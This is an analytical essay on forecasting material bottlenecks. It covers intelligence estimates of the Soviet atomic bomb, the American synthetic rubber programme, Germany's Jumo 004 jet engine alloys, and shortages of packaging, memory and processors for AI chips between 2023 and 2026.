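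Analysts could also have found evidence of more ore in published sources. Time magazine reported that D. B. Shimkin of Harvard had found uranium deposits, from Ukraine to far eastern Siberia, described in Soviet geological publications. The search for such deposits predated the bomb, and *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the Soviet project back to a Central Asian radium mine discovered at the end of the 19th century.

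The Soviets used the ore to make plutonium in a graphite-moderated reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts a 1946 meeting at which Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, told Stalin that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. American intelligence was tracking heavy water, the other suitable moderator, and had proof of a large Soviet effort to produce it. In July 1949 the State Department calculated that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they used heavy water alone. It had heard "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite, though it did not rule graphite out.

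Kurchatov's first experimental reactor started up on December 25, 1946. The production reactor followed in mid-1948 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, was working satisfactorily that autumn. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) inferred from the test that a production reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

The dates suggest that American experience was a very good timeline for the Soviet programme, although Steury argues that it was not a valid one. The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, about three weeks longer than the Americans. If analysts had known that the first Soviet reactor started on Christmas Day 1946, they could have added the American interval and predicted a test in early August 1949. Instead they assumed that it had started in mid- to late 1947, an assumption that Lowenhaupt calls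 crucial to their forecast that mid-1950 was the earliest date for a test.

### The Bitterfeld calcium

The best evidence about the Soviet programme came from a former I. G. Farben chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the plant told the Americans in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kg of metallic calcium a day. Trucks were taking away the calcium, which was labelled for the Soviet Union. A plutonium reactor needs very pure uranium metal, which can be made by heating a uranium compound with calcium to remove the oxygen or fluorine.

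By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the story, and the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month of calcium so pure that the plant had to distil it. Lowenhaupt's first-hand account gives 30 tons as the Soviet requirement, though Steury describes it as the amount the plant was shipping. Output was probably lower at first. The engineer's figure of 500 kg a day comes to about 15 tons a month, and the plant had trouble getting vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel.

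Steury also compares the 30 tons a month with total American production of 3 to 5 tons a year, but Lowenhaupt gives that figure for non-atomic uses only, and the American atomic programme bought calcium as well. The Soviet order was still very large. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for manufacturers of radio tubes, along with some alloys for railway bearings. German industry did not need 30 tons a month of distilled calcium.

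To check for other explanations, the investigators surveyed non-atomic uses of calcium in Britain, America and continental Europe. The Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, both of which absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. An American laboratory analysed samples and found the calcium adequate for atomic use. A source inside the plant supplied papers for three railway cars of calcium that left on July 26, 1947, for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked on uranium metal for Germany during the war, was making it there for the Soviets. Analysts also used wartime aerial photographs of Bitterfeld to find and measure the building.

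A ton of calcium was enough to produce about two tons of uranium, so 30 tons of calcium a month implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts reported in June 1947 that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But they argued that the Soviets had too little ore for such a programme, and they based their conclusion on the ore estimate.

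That was a mistake even if the reserves were as small as they thought. At 60 tons a month, the uranium in hand and in the ground would have lasted more than three and a half years, long enough to supply a first bomb and many more. The reserve estimate also counted only the deposits that outsiders knew about, so the true supply could easily have been larger. The calcium order, however, came from people who knew what their own mines could produce and were buying enough calcium to process it. It could have reflected an overambitious plan, but it was good reason to doubt the ore figure. Lowenhaupt says the analysts never considered that the Soviets might have full information when making their plans, and calls this hubris.

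Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom had scientific backgrounds, were uncomfortable with information from secret sources and trusted geology more. He adds that the CIA's estimates office was busy with other subjects. None of the about 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, directly blamed the ore estimates in a memorandum a month after the test.

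If analysts had taken the calcium seriously, they would have improved their forecast of the program's scale more than their forecast of the date. The first production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts, as American intelligence learned in 1956. But by the mid-1950s the Soviets had perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts, although the analysts had thought Soviet ore could not support even 500.

The calcium records contained one clue about timing. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity limits derived from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more practical ones. The analysts inferred that Soviet physicists had been testing a partial mock-up of a reactor, but the full experimental reactor had started up between those two dates. The limits also suggested a graphite reactor, which needs purer uranium than a heavy-water one, but nobody drew that conclusion.

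By mid-1949 the uranium estimates based on calcium and on ore had moved closer together. The distilled calcium made so far could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate implied 850 tons and possibly 1,320. The committee responded by assuming that the Soviets had one large graphite reactor or a heavy-water reactor, and kept mid-1953 as its forecast date for the first Soviet bomb.

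Other officials were confident enough in the calcium evidence to plan sabotage. In 1948 the British intelligence officer Eric Welsh proposed having an agent at Bitterfeld slip boron into the calcium to spoil the uranium. The Americans supplied a specially concentrated form of boron that routine tests were unlikely to detect. But Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium that July for about a year, probably because a plant in the Soviet Union had taken over the work. Raw calcium would have needed a larger dose of boron, which the agent refused to add. The Soviets tested their bomb before anyone could carry out the plan.

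### Secrecy, "five years" and Stalin

Gordin observes that people with more secret information tended to give later dates. Groves, who had the most, knew about the near-monopoly on ore and understood how hard the American plants had been to build. Most outside commentators knew little about either. The physicists thought the physics was the hard part, and they knew Soviet physicists were good at it.

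The pattern is loose, though. Compton, who had run the Chicago laboratory, gave 1952 as his earliest date, and the journalist William Laurence also chose 1952. The British committee, which had access to secret intelligence, made a more accurate forecast than Szilard. Much of the pattern depends on Groves's forecast, and he also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers.

Scholars also disagree about who should have been making the forecasts. Houghton, in his history of US atomic intelligence, blames the dismantling of Groves's wartime organisation and the scattering of its work across several agencies. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Gallagher and Rovner object that the larger problem was the exclusion of outside scientists from government work. Neither explanation fits the calcium episode well, because several agencies cooperated in collecting the evidence and it reached trained scientists, many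 of them from the Manhattan Project.

Gordin's second explanation is that forecasters rarely said what they were forecasting. "Five years" might mean five years until the Soviets understood how to make a bomb, had a working reactor, tested a weapon, built a stockpile or could deliver bombs to America. People also said "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the present. Because so many people gave the same figure, it sounded like a consensus, but their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted. Groves's forecast of September 1945, which allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial work, was also ambiguous. It put the bomb in 1953 if the industrial work had to wait for the science, but perhaps in 1950 if the two could overlap, as they had in the Manhattan Project.

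Vague milestones don't explain the CIA's error, however, because by 1948 its analysts were forecasting a completed first bomb or a first test, and they still missed by nearly four years. Their dates were mid-1950 and mid-1953. Mid-1950 follows from their assumption about the first reactor, and 1953 had been the end of their range since October 1946 and did not move as time passed. This counts against Gordin's reading of the dates as another version of "five years", which rests on mid-1950 being five years after the first American bombs and mid-1953 being five years away when the analysts wrote.

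Mid-1953 would have been a good forecast for when the Soviets would begin producing deliverable weapons in quantity. According to Burr, they did not do so until 1953, and had only a handful at the end of 1951.

Gordin's last explanation is that Groves judged what the economy of a country wrecked by war could do under normal circumstances, whereas Stalin could take labour and materials from an impoverished population, seize factories in Central and Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia at the same time. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, also credits the planned economy with letting the leadership concentrate everything the project needed. Groves had mentioned this possibility in his letter of December 1945, when he wrote about disregarding the costs of production, but he seems not to have considered it likely enough to change his forecast.

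### Was Groves right about the obstacles?

Gordin partly defends Groves, who had predicted the obstacles that slowed the Soviets most: a shortage of uranium, damaged heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians. Gordin argues that the physicists predicted the date more accurately because they had concentrated on the one part of the work that state terror could not speed up.

This is a fair defence of Groves's understanding of the problem, but it does little to justify his dates. He could know that a shortage would be the main cause of delay without knowing whether the delay would last two years or fifteen. He based his estimate of its length partly on what American industrialists told him in May and June 1945, which Houghton's article describes. A DuPont official said the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plant like Hanford. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, was more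 careful. He thought it would take them at least four or five years even with the basic plans, partly because DuPont had depended on 10,000 to 15,000 other companies. James Rafferty of Union Carbide allowed at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge, and five for its key component alone.

Carpenter slightly overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build a plutonium plant. Four or five years from June 1945 meant mid-1949 to mid-1950, but the Soviets had a production reactor running in 1948. Rafferty's ten-year forecast did not apply to the first bomb, because the Soviets made it with plutonium. When the CIA reviewed the evidence after the test, it still knew of only laboratory-scale Soviet work on separating uranium.

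Groves combined these estimates in a June 1948 magazine article, arguing that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if America had sent them every blueprint at the end of the war. To show the size of the job, he pointed out that the diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 drawings. But the Manhattan Project had pursued several methods at once, and a rival needed only one of them. Houghton calls this mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had.

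Groves would have made a better forecast by simply assuming that the Soviets would take as long as the Americans had, which was three and a half years by Gordin's count. If the Soviets started in earnest in August 1945, they would then have finished in early 1949, about six months earlier than they did. One success is weak evidence for a forecast, however, and the only other case was the German failure. The Soviets could also build on earlier research. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported that a study by the Rand Corporation, a research organisation, found Soviet nuclear physics as advanced in 1939 and 1940 as any other country's.

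### Spies and a proven design

The forecasters also left out espionage. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project had passed on a good deal about its work, but according to Steury, until at least 1950 the CIA's estimates office did not believe the Soviets had benefited. Groves, who knew the most about the spying, seems not to have allowed for it either.

Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. The British committee's forecast would then have been correct, and those of Szilard, Bethe and Seitz roughly correct. The CIA's most probable date would still have been about two to three years too late, so spying cannot account for most of that error.

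Even without spies, the Soviets would have known that a bomb could work, which nobody knew in 1942. The US government had also published an official technical history of its project in August 1945. The Soviets gave priority to copying the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, so they were much surer than Groves had been of how much material they needed. They still had to find the ore, purify the uranium and graphite, and build and run the reactor. They took as long as the Americans had to get from first reactor to first test, so poorer ore and weaker industry probably cancelled out whatever time the copied design saved them at that stage.

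## Synthetic rubber and German jet engines in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the United States and Germany each used substitution to overcome a shortage of materials. Those shortages had looked as hard to overcome as poor ore did to the American analysts who forecast the Soviet bomb a few years later. When Japan cut off America's natural rubber, the US government built 51 plants to make synthetic rubber. Germany was short of the metals that jet engines seemed to require, so the engine maker Junkers redesigned its engine to use far less of them, mainly through new alloys and a new blade design.

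### Running out of rubber

In February 1942 Japan captured Singapore, and it soon held nearly all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) puts the loss at 97 percent of the American supply. American factories had used 781,000 long tons of rubber in 1941 (a long ton is slightly more than a metric ton). The stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate. It included 114,000 tons that left the Far East between Pearl Harbor and the fall of Singapore, according to a Library of Congress history, *Technical Reports and Standards*.

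That August President Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch, James Conant of Harvard and Karl Compton of MIT to study the problem. Their *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (1942) set out a balance sheet for the eighteen months from July 1, 1942.

| Item | Long tons |
|---|---|
| Natural rubber in stock | 578,000 |
| Expected imports | 53,000 |
| Military and other essential needs, with no tyres for private cars | 842,000 |
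| Shortfall for synthetic rubber to fill | 211,000 |

The synthetic programme would cover the shortfall if every plant opened on schedule and worked properly. The country would then make 400,000 tons of Buna S, the main type, in 1943. But the committee warned that a four-month delay would reduce this to less than 200,000 tons, and that supplies would then run out.

A four-month delay could roughly halve the year's output because new plants produce most of it in the last few months. If monthly output rises in a straight line from zero, total output grows with the square of the time. Eight months of production would then yield (8/12)² = 44 percent of what twelve months would, or about 178,000 tons instead of 400,000. Actual output in 1943 was 182,000 tons, so the programme performed much as if it had started four months late.

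The country still did not run out of rubber. Its rubber director, William Jeffers, counted 443,000 tons of natural rubber in stock at the start of 1943, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*. The committee had expected only 328,000. By the end of the year the stock was down to 140,000 tons, 84,000 below the committee's forecast. The country had therefore drawn about 199,000 tons more from its stock than the committee had forecast, which covered most of the shortfall in synthetic rubber.

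Saving rubber also helped. The tyres on America's 27 million cars contained about a million tons of rubber, more than the stockpile, so the committee recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and nationwide petrol rationing. Petrol was not short, but rationing it was the surest way to keep people from wearing out their tyres.

### A known process at an untried scale

Unlike Groves in 1942, the planners of the rubber programme knew that their product worked. The German company I. G. Farben had been making Buna commercially since 1936, according to Time's *Synthetic Rubber*, and the Soviet Union had made synthetic rubber for more than ten years. In the United States, DuPont was selling neoprene, a speciality rubber, and the tyre companies Goodrich and Goodyear had rubbers of their own. Wood (1940) reported in *Synthetic Rubbers*, a review for the US standards bureau, that commercial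 production had already grown greatly in America and abroad. The planners still had to build the industry. The committee thought this would normally take a dozen years, and noted that nobody had yet carried out any of the three manufacturing steps on anything like the planned scale.

Patents were a possible obstacle. In 1930, Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a joint company with I. G. Farben to share new technology. A 1939 agreement gave Standard Oil the rights to Buna in the United States, Britain and France, according to PSLC, a teaching website on polymers. Field reports that Standard Oil used legal pressure to make its version the wartime standard. Under the government programme, the companies agreed to share patents and information, and on March 26, 1942 they settled on a common formula for Buna S, which they renamed GR-S, for "government rubber".

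The sharing was incomplete. Until August 1942 only one government agency could pass on the big rubber companies' knowledge of how to mix GR-S for manufacture, and another agency spent six weeks getting it released. In February the Soviets had also offered to exchange technical information, but the government failed to take up the offer. The committee thought that plants using Soviet processes might otherwise have been well on the way to completion.

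In May 1942 officials also chose a single design for the plants that would combine the ingredients of GR-S, mainly to save scarce construction materials. It was a compromise between four companies' designs, and nobody had operated such a plant. Conant and colleagues had doubts about it but recommended finishing one plant quickly to gain experience instead of reopening the choice. They also opposed all further changes of process, because "in war one cannot wait upon perfection."

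### Grain or oil

GR-S consists of about three parts butadiene, a gas, to one part styrene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene became the bottleneck because it had no other commercial use and therefore no existing output to divert. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) reports that the government financed 16 butadiene plants and five styrene plants.

Manufacturers could make butadiene from petroleum, natural gas or alcohol. Standard Oil's original plan relied entirely on petroleum. In March 1942 the government planned to make only 40,000 tons of GR-S a year from alcohol-based butadiene. The government raised the figure to 220,000 in May, after officials found distilling capacity they had overlooked. Farm-state senators wanted more, since the country had large grain surpluses. By September the plan called for 242,000 tons from alcohol and 463,000 from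 oil and gas.

The alcohol plants did far better than the oil plants. The first opened in February 1943 and all three were running by August, but the three largest of the five oil-based plants that Field lists did not open until 1944. Up to June 1944, the month of the Normandy landings, the alcohol plants made 76 percent of the butadiene (321,000 of 425,000 tons), though the plan had assigned them only about a third of capacity. The alcohol plants needed simpler equipment, and whiskey distillers had already converted much of their capacity to industrial alcohol.

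Field concludes that a programme based on alcohol from the start would have been faster and cheaper in wartime, and blames Standard's commercial interests for the reliance on oil. The oil plants were probably delayed in part because they competed with the aviation fuel programme for equipment. That hardly weakens the case for alcohol, which needed less of the scarce equipment. Oil was the cheaper raw material in the long run, and the postwar industry used it.

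The larger delay came before the United States entered the war. In September 1940 officials told Roosevelt that synthetic rubber plants would take 18 months to build. By that estimate, plants started then would have been ready in about March 1942, just after Singapore fell. But Jesse Jones, who controlled government lending and thought the danger exaggerated, cancelled the programme in February 1941, and at the time of Pearl Harbor nobody had started building a butadiene plant. The first alcohol plant was ready 14 months after Pearl Harbor and the largest oil plant after 26, so the 18-month estimate was reasonable as an average but too short for the plants the original plan depended on.

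### Output and the next bottleneck

PSLC gives the output of GR-S from 1942. The last column follows Field's account.

| Year | GR-S output, tons | What held back supplies of rubber goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | None from the government programme | Supplies of natural rubber still sufficient |
| 1942 | 3,721 | Loss of Asian rubber; synthetic plants still under construction |
| 1943 | 182,259 | Butadiene |
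| 1944 | 670,268 | Natural rubber for blending, mixing capacity, then labour |
| 1945 | 756,042 | Carbon black, a filler, in the first half of the year |

In 1941 synthetics of all kinds made up about 1 percent of the rubber in American products, or roughly 8,000 tons. By 1945 they made up 85 percent, according to Wilson's *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs to the War Production Board* (1945).

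Forecasts of this growth were mostly too high. Time's *The Die Is Cast* reported that rubber companies hoped in 1942 for 275,000 tons of synthetic rubber the following year. In 1943 Jeffers expected 254,000 tons of all types. The Bay of Plenty Times' *Synthetic Rubber* (1942) reported that Jones, once the programme's chief sceptic, told Congress in December 1942 that output would reach about 1,000,000 tons a year by the end of 1943. Output of GR-S, by far the largest part of the programme, reached only two-thirds of that in all of 1944.

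When butadiene became plentiful, other inputs ran short. Most products still needed some natural rubber, and aircraft tyres could use no other kind. The committee's technical advisers had expected natural rubber to supply about 10 percent of needs. Wilson gives its share in 1945 as 15 percent, while Field puts it at about 30 percent at the end of the war. By December 1944 the natural stockpile had shrunk to 94,000 tons, while synthetic rubber that factories could not use was piling up. Mixing the two kinds also took up to a third longer than working natural rubber alone. The committee had foreseen a shortage of factory capacity in 1944 but advised officials to wait until April 1943 to decide whether to expand.

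Accounts differ on whether the shortage affected the war. Wilson, who was in charge of rubber at the end, wrote that it had delayed no military operation. Field argues that it probably ruled out an invasion of France in 1943. American rubber consumption was 222,000 tons higher in 1944 than in 1943. If that extra rubber had been needed a year earlier, emptying the stockpile would still have left a shortfall of 83,000 tons. This calculation is rough because it attributes the whole increase to the invasion. Field also acknowledges that landing craft were short.

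A larger stockpile would have been simpler. Field estimates that buying and storing enough natural rubber to replace all the wartime synthetic would have cost about $780 million, against $2.16 billion to build and run the plants. Rubber could also have been grown at home. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an Army major, recommended subsidies for guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026) suggests that following this advice would have made synthetic rubber unnecessary, but by Field's figures, guayule planted from 1935 could have replaced only about a third of it. Guayule takes four years to mature, so the money Congress voted for it in March 1942 came too late.

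### The metals in a jet engine

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine, which drives the compressor. The turbine's blades sit in the hot gas while their rotation pulls them outwards. Ordinary steel weakens, slowly stretches and corrodes in that heat. Alloys rich in nickel or cobalt stay strong at much higher temperatures, and chromium forms a surface layer that protects the metal from the gas. When the British engineer Frank Whittle proposed a jet engine, the Air Ministry replied that no material could withstand the stresses, according to ASME's *Frank Whittle*. British engines later used an alloy called Nimonic, which *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (Budrass, 2018) describes as about half nickel.

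Germany could not spare such metals in quantity. At Junkers, Anselm Franz's team first built the Jumo 004A, a version with no restrictions on materials. Two of these engines powered the first jet flight of the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter on July 18, 1942. Warbirds Resource Group's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* says that the German Air Ministry then ordered 80 engines, but that the 004A needed too much nickel, cobalt and molybdenum for mass production. Junkers was already working on its replacement, the 004B. Budrass dates the start of that design to shortly after the 004A first ran in October 1940, so the team could learn whether the engine worked while designing a version that a factory could make.

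| | Jumo 004A | Jumo 004B |
|---|---|---|
| Hot parts other than blades | Alloys containing scarce metals | Mild steel with an aluminium coating |
| Turbine blades | Solid, uncooled, heat-resistant alloy | Hollow, air-cooled sheet metal: first Tinidur (30 percent nickel), later Cromadur (no nickel) |
| Service life | About 140 hours | 25 hours |
| Weight | 100 kg heavier | 100 kg lighter |

Fandom's *Junkers Jumo 004* gives the composition of Cromadur as 12 percent chromium, 18 percent manganese and 70 percent iron. Air from the compressor flowed through the hollow blades, which let a poorer alloy withstand the same gas. The least reliable figure in the table is the 004A's service life, which comes from an aviation forum discussion, *Materials needed to construct the Junkers Jumo 004*.

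An engine life of 25 hours would have been far too short for an airliner, but it was acceptable for German warplanes in wartime. German engines were normally meant to run 100 hours between overhauls. In 1942 investigators found that the average Bf 109 fighter on the Eastern Front lasted only 65 hours before it was lost or beyond repair, and the average Fw 190 in the west only 25. Much of the engines' durability was therefore wasted, so German factories lowered their standards across the industry.

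If aircraft had survived longer, the engines' short life would have cancelled some of the metal savings. An engine that lasts 25 flying hours instead of 140 must be replaced 5.6 times as often, so the redesign saves a metal only if it cuts the amount in each engine by more than that factor. Nickel-free blades easily met this condition, but halving the nickel in each engine would not have.

Substituting materials also seems to have caused delays. According to the forum discussion, the new alloys changed the blades' vibration frequencies, which forced another redesign. Budrass also describes a serious vibration fault in the turbine in late 1943, which Junkers solved with the help of Max Bentele, an engineer from its rival Heinkel.

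### Hitler's bomber

In the spring of 1944, Germany had too few jet engines to field a large force of Me 262 fighters. Junkers delivered 234 Jumo 004Bs in the second quarter of the year and 894 in the third. Each aircraft needed two, so these were enough for at most 117 aircraft and then 447, with no engines left as spares. Critics have long argued that Hitler kept a decisive fighter out of the air when he ordered in May 1944 that the Me 262 enter service as a bomber. The engine figures make that unlikely for the period before the summer, because a fighter needed the same two engines as a bomber.

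The order may have done more harm from July onwards, when engines were arriving by the hundred and the air force had to decide how to use them. Politics could also have slowed engine production. Budrass says that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, deliberately withheld resources from the Me 262 and its engine to damage Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement. But after Milch decided on May 25, 1943, to mass-produce the engine, much of the year before the first sizeable deliveries went into retooling factories, training workers and fixing the vibration.

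### Did scarcity speed the jets up?

Hermione Giffard argues in *Making Jet Engines in World War II* that Germany built so many jets largely because they could replace more expensive piston engines. In her account, the Air Ministry had failed to develop better piston engines and was short of metal, fuel and labour, so it turned to an engine that was crude but easier to make. A widely repeated estimate is that a Jumo 004B took about 375 hours of labour to build, against 1,400 for the BMW 801 piston engine. If Giffard is right, shortages brought the jets into service sooner.

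Budrass, whose own research Giffard largely leaves out, rejects most of this. He cites the minutes of a May 25, 1943 meeting, where officials were enthusiastic about the engine's performance and one called it more mature than any piston engine. Jets did not solve the fuel problem either. The U-boats needed most of the diesel, so Milch had to switch two plants from aviation petrol to diesel for the jets. Germany also had a powerful new piston engine, the Jumo 213, which could go into a lengthened Fw 190 with little disruption to production. Switching to jets, by contrast, meant retooling much of Junkers and accepting a drop in output while workers learned.

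This is good evidence that performance drove the decision in 1943, but weaker evidence about the scale of production that followed. On that point, Budrass's own account partly supports Giffard. As Germany stopped building bombers in 1944, Junkers lost contracts worth almost 1.6 billion marks and moved its workers to the Jumo 004, an engine it had designed for cheap materials and mass production. These workers included a very large number of slave workers, and thousands of other prisoners had died building the underground factories. The firm calculated that it could be making up to 5,000 engines a month by September 1945. Scarcity probably did not make Germany choose the jet, but it had forced Junkers to design an engine whose production could expand quickly when labour became available.

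Germany built about 6,500 jet engines by the end of the war. Britain built 745 and the United States 296, according to IMechE's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, although both had much better access to nickel. A forecaster in 1942 who knew Germany's alloy stocks and the contents of a Jumo 004A would have calculated a low limit on the number of components Germany could make, and would have predicted a few prototypes or a small elite force. But Tinidur raised the limit that nickel set on blade production, and Cromadur removed it. The forecaster would also have been wrong about the cause of the delay, because vibration and retooling held the engine back after Junkers had found a way around the metal shortages.

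## AI chips, 2023 to 2026: processors, memory and packaging

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips for training or running AI models. Since 2023 their designers have wanted more of them than the supply chain can make. Junkers redesigned its engine to get round a shortage of metals, but accelerator designers have had less room to do that because they need three things that only a few companies can supply: a very advanced processor, a special kind of memory, and a packaging process that joins the two. Packaging ran short first, then memory, and by September 2026 advanced processors were short too.

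### From wafer to server

Production begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, builds transistors on it layer by layer, using lithography machines to print the patterns. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces nearly all leading accelerators. The industry labels each process generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Most accelerators have used the 5-nanometre generation, which includes a variant sold as 4-nanometre, and designers are now moving to 3 nanometres.

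A finished wafer carries dozens of identical processors, called dies, which TSMC tests and cuts apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies of these generations typically work. Large dies have the lowest yields, since each one is more likely to contain a flaw.

A processor this fast would sit idle much of the time waiting for data from ordinary memory. Designers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it.

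Packaging connects the processor to its memory. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC first sets the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. The interposer is needed because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. TSMC then mounts the assembly on a substrate. A failure at this stage is expensive because both the processor and the memory already attached to it are scrapped.

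Manufacturers mount the finished package on a circuit board with its power components, then build the boards into servers. Data centres install the servers in racks with networking, cooling and a power supply, which is also subject to shortages.

| Time before shipment | Step |
|---|---|
| About 16 weeks | TSMC fabricates the processor |
| About 10 weeks | The finished wafer leaves the fab |
| About 8 weeks | Packaging begins, and the HBM has to be on hand |
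| None | The accelerator ships |

The 16-week and 8-week figures come from Epoch AI's first study of these components, and the 10-week figure comes from a later study that counts from the finished wafer. Actual times vary; packaging, for example, can start 6 to 10 weeks before shipment. An accelerator that ships in late April typically contains a processor from around New Year, a gap of four months that is still short compared with the time needed to build any of the plants.

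### Packaging first, then memory

Epoch AI's first study estimated that the four largest designers of accelerators, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers. With a revised method, Epoch AI puts the shares at about 87 percent of CoWoS, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of wafers. The quarterly figures show supply pressure shifting from packaging to memory.

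| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 98% | 64% |
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 99% | 85% |
| Mid-2025 (Q3) | 86% | 92% |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025. Memory supply tightened, partly because new accelerators carried far more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its H200 has 141 GB and its B300 has 288 GB, so the memory in 100 H200s is enough for only about 49 B300s. Supply also tightened because Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole HBM market only doubled.

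The other reason was American export policy. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US restrictions took effect in December 2024. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month, worth about $1.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The restrictions then freed supply for American designers, who soon used it all. Without the restrictions, memory would probably have become the tightest input sooner.

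Export policy also wasted packaging capacity when it was scarcest. Nvidia had built 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips for the Chinese market that it could not sell after new restrictions in April 2025. It had finished most of them in the first months of that year, when the four designers were using 99 percent of CoWoS capacity.

Packaging held back production even though it was a fairly small expense. In 2024 the four designers spent $22.0 billion on chip components, of which $4.0 billion went to packaging. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the cost rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19 to 15 percent. A forecaster who assumed the largest expense was the bottleneck would have watched memory throughout and missed the first shortage, which was in packaging.

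### How good are the estimates?

Epoch infers TSMC's packaging capacity and the number of accelerators chip designers make, because the companies don't publish these figures. To estimate demand, it divides each company's accelerator revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. It adds chips that have been made but not sold, and shifts the figures earlier by the lags in the table of steps. It then multiplies the number of chips by what each one needs, allowing for parts lost in production.

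Epoch estimates the supply of each component differently. For processors, it starts from TSMC's reported revenue. In one quarter of late 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90 percent of the world's capacity, world production was about 445,000. For packaging, Epoch takes analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. For memory, it uses Micron's figures for the total market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and suppliers' disclosures.

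Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch uses a Monte Carlo simulation. According to Epoch AI's FAQ, the simulation picks each input at random from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. Epoch publishes the middle result, with a range that covers 90 percent of the runs. The range reflects uncertainty in the inputs, but not mistakes in the structure of the model. For example, Epoch does not model inventories for Google and Amazon, and says this probably makes their use of memory look too low.

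Epoch's annual estimates are fairly close to outside ones. Epoch estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 52,000. The gap is wider for Google, with 81,000 from Epoch and 96,000 from JP Morgan, though the bank's figure may include other companies' chips. Epoch's estimate of unsold H20s also matches independent reports.

The quarterly figures are less certain, and the two most striking ones are among the least certain. Epoch calls the packaging estimate for early 2025 fragile because demand was so close to supply that, in many runs of the simulation, the four companies used more packaging than was available. The memory estimate for late 2025 depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory belongs to that quarter. The general shift from packaging to memory is much more certain than the quarter in which it happened.

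Suppliers' reports are better evidence of a shortage than these four companies' high share of the supply. Few other companies buy HBM or CoWoS, so the four would take most of the supply even in a glut. TSMC's chief executive said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, and SK hynix and Micron sold all the HBM they could make in 2025. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines to equip them.

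Average figures for packaging capacity can also hide a shortage of one type. In mid-2025, some capacity for the older type of CoWoS went unused, while the newer type that Nvidia needed for its Blackwell chips remained scarce.

### Why processors were the softer limit

Phones, PCs and networking equipment use the same advanced wafers as accelerators. Apple alone probably bought more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four accelerator designers combined. If AI companies use 10 percent of the wafer supply, they can double their use as soon as other buyers give up 11 percent of theirs. With 97 percent of the HBM, they could gain only the remaining 3 percent by outbidding other buyers, and any further increase would require new capacity.

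TSMC does not auction its wafers, so "outbidding" is a simplification. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company avoids sudden price rises and works with customers to divide the supply. But customers who commit early and in volume do get more, and TSMC can shift production among processor generations more readily than packaging plants and memory makers could.

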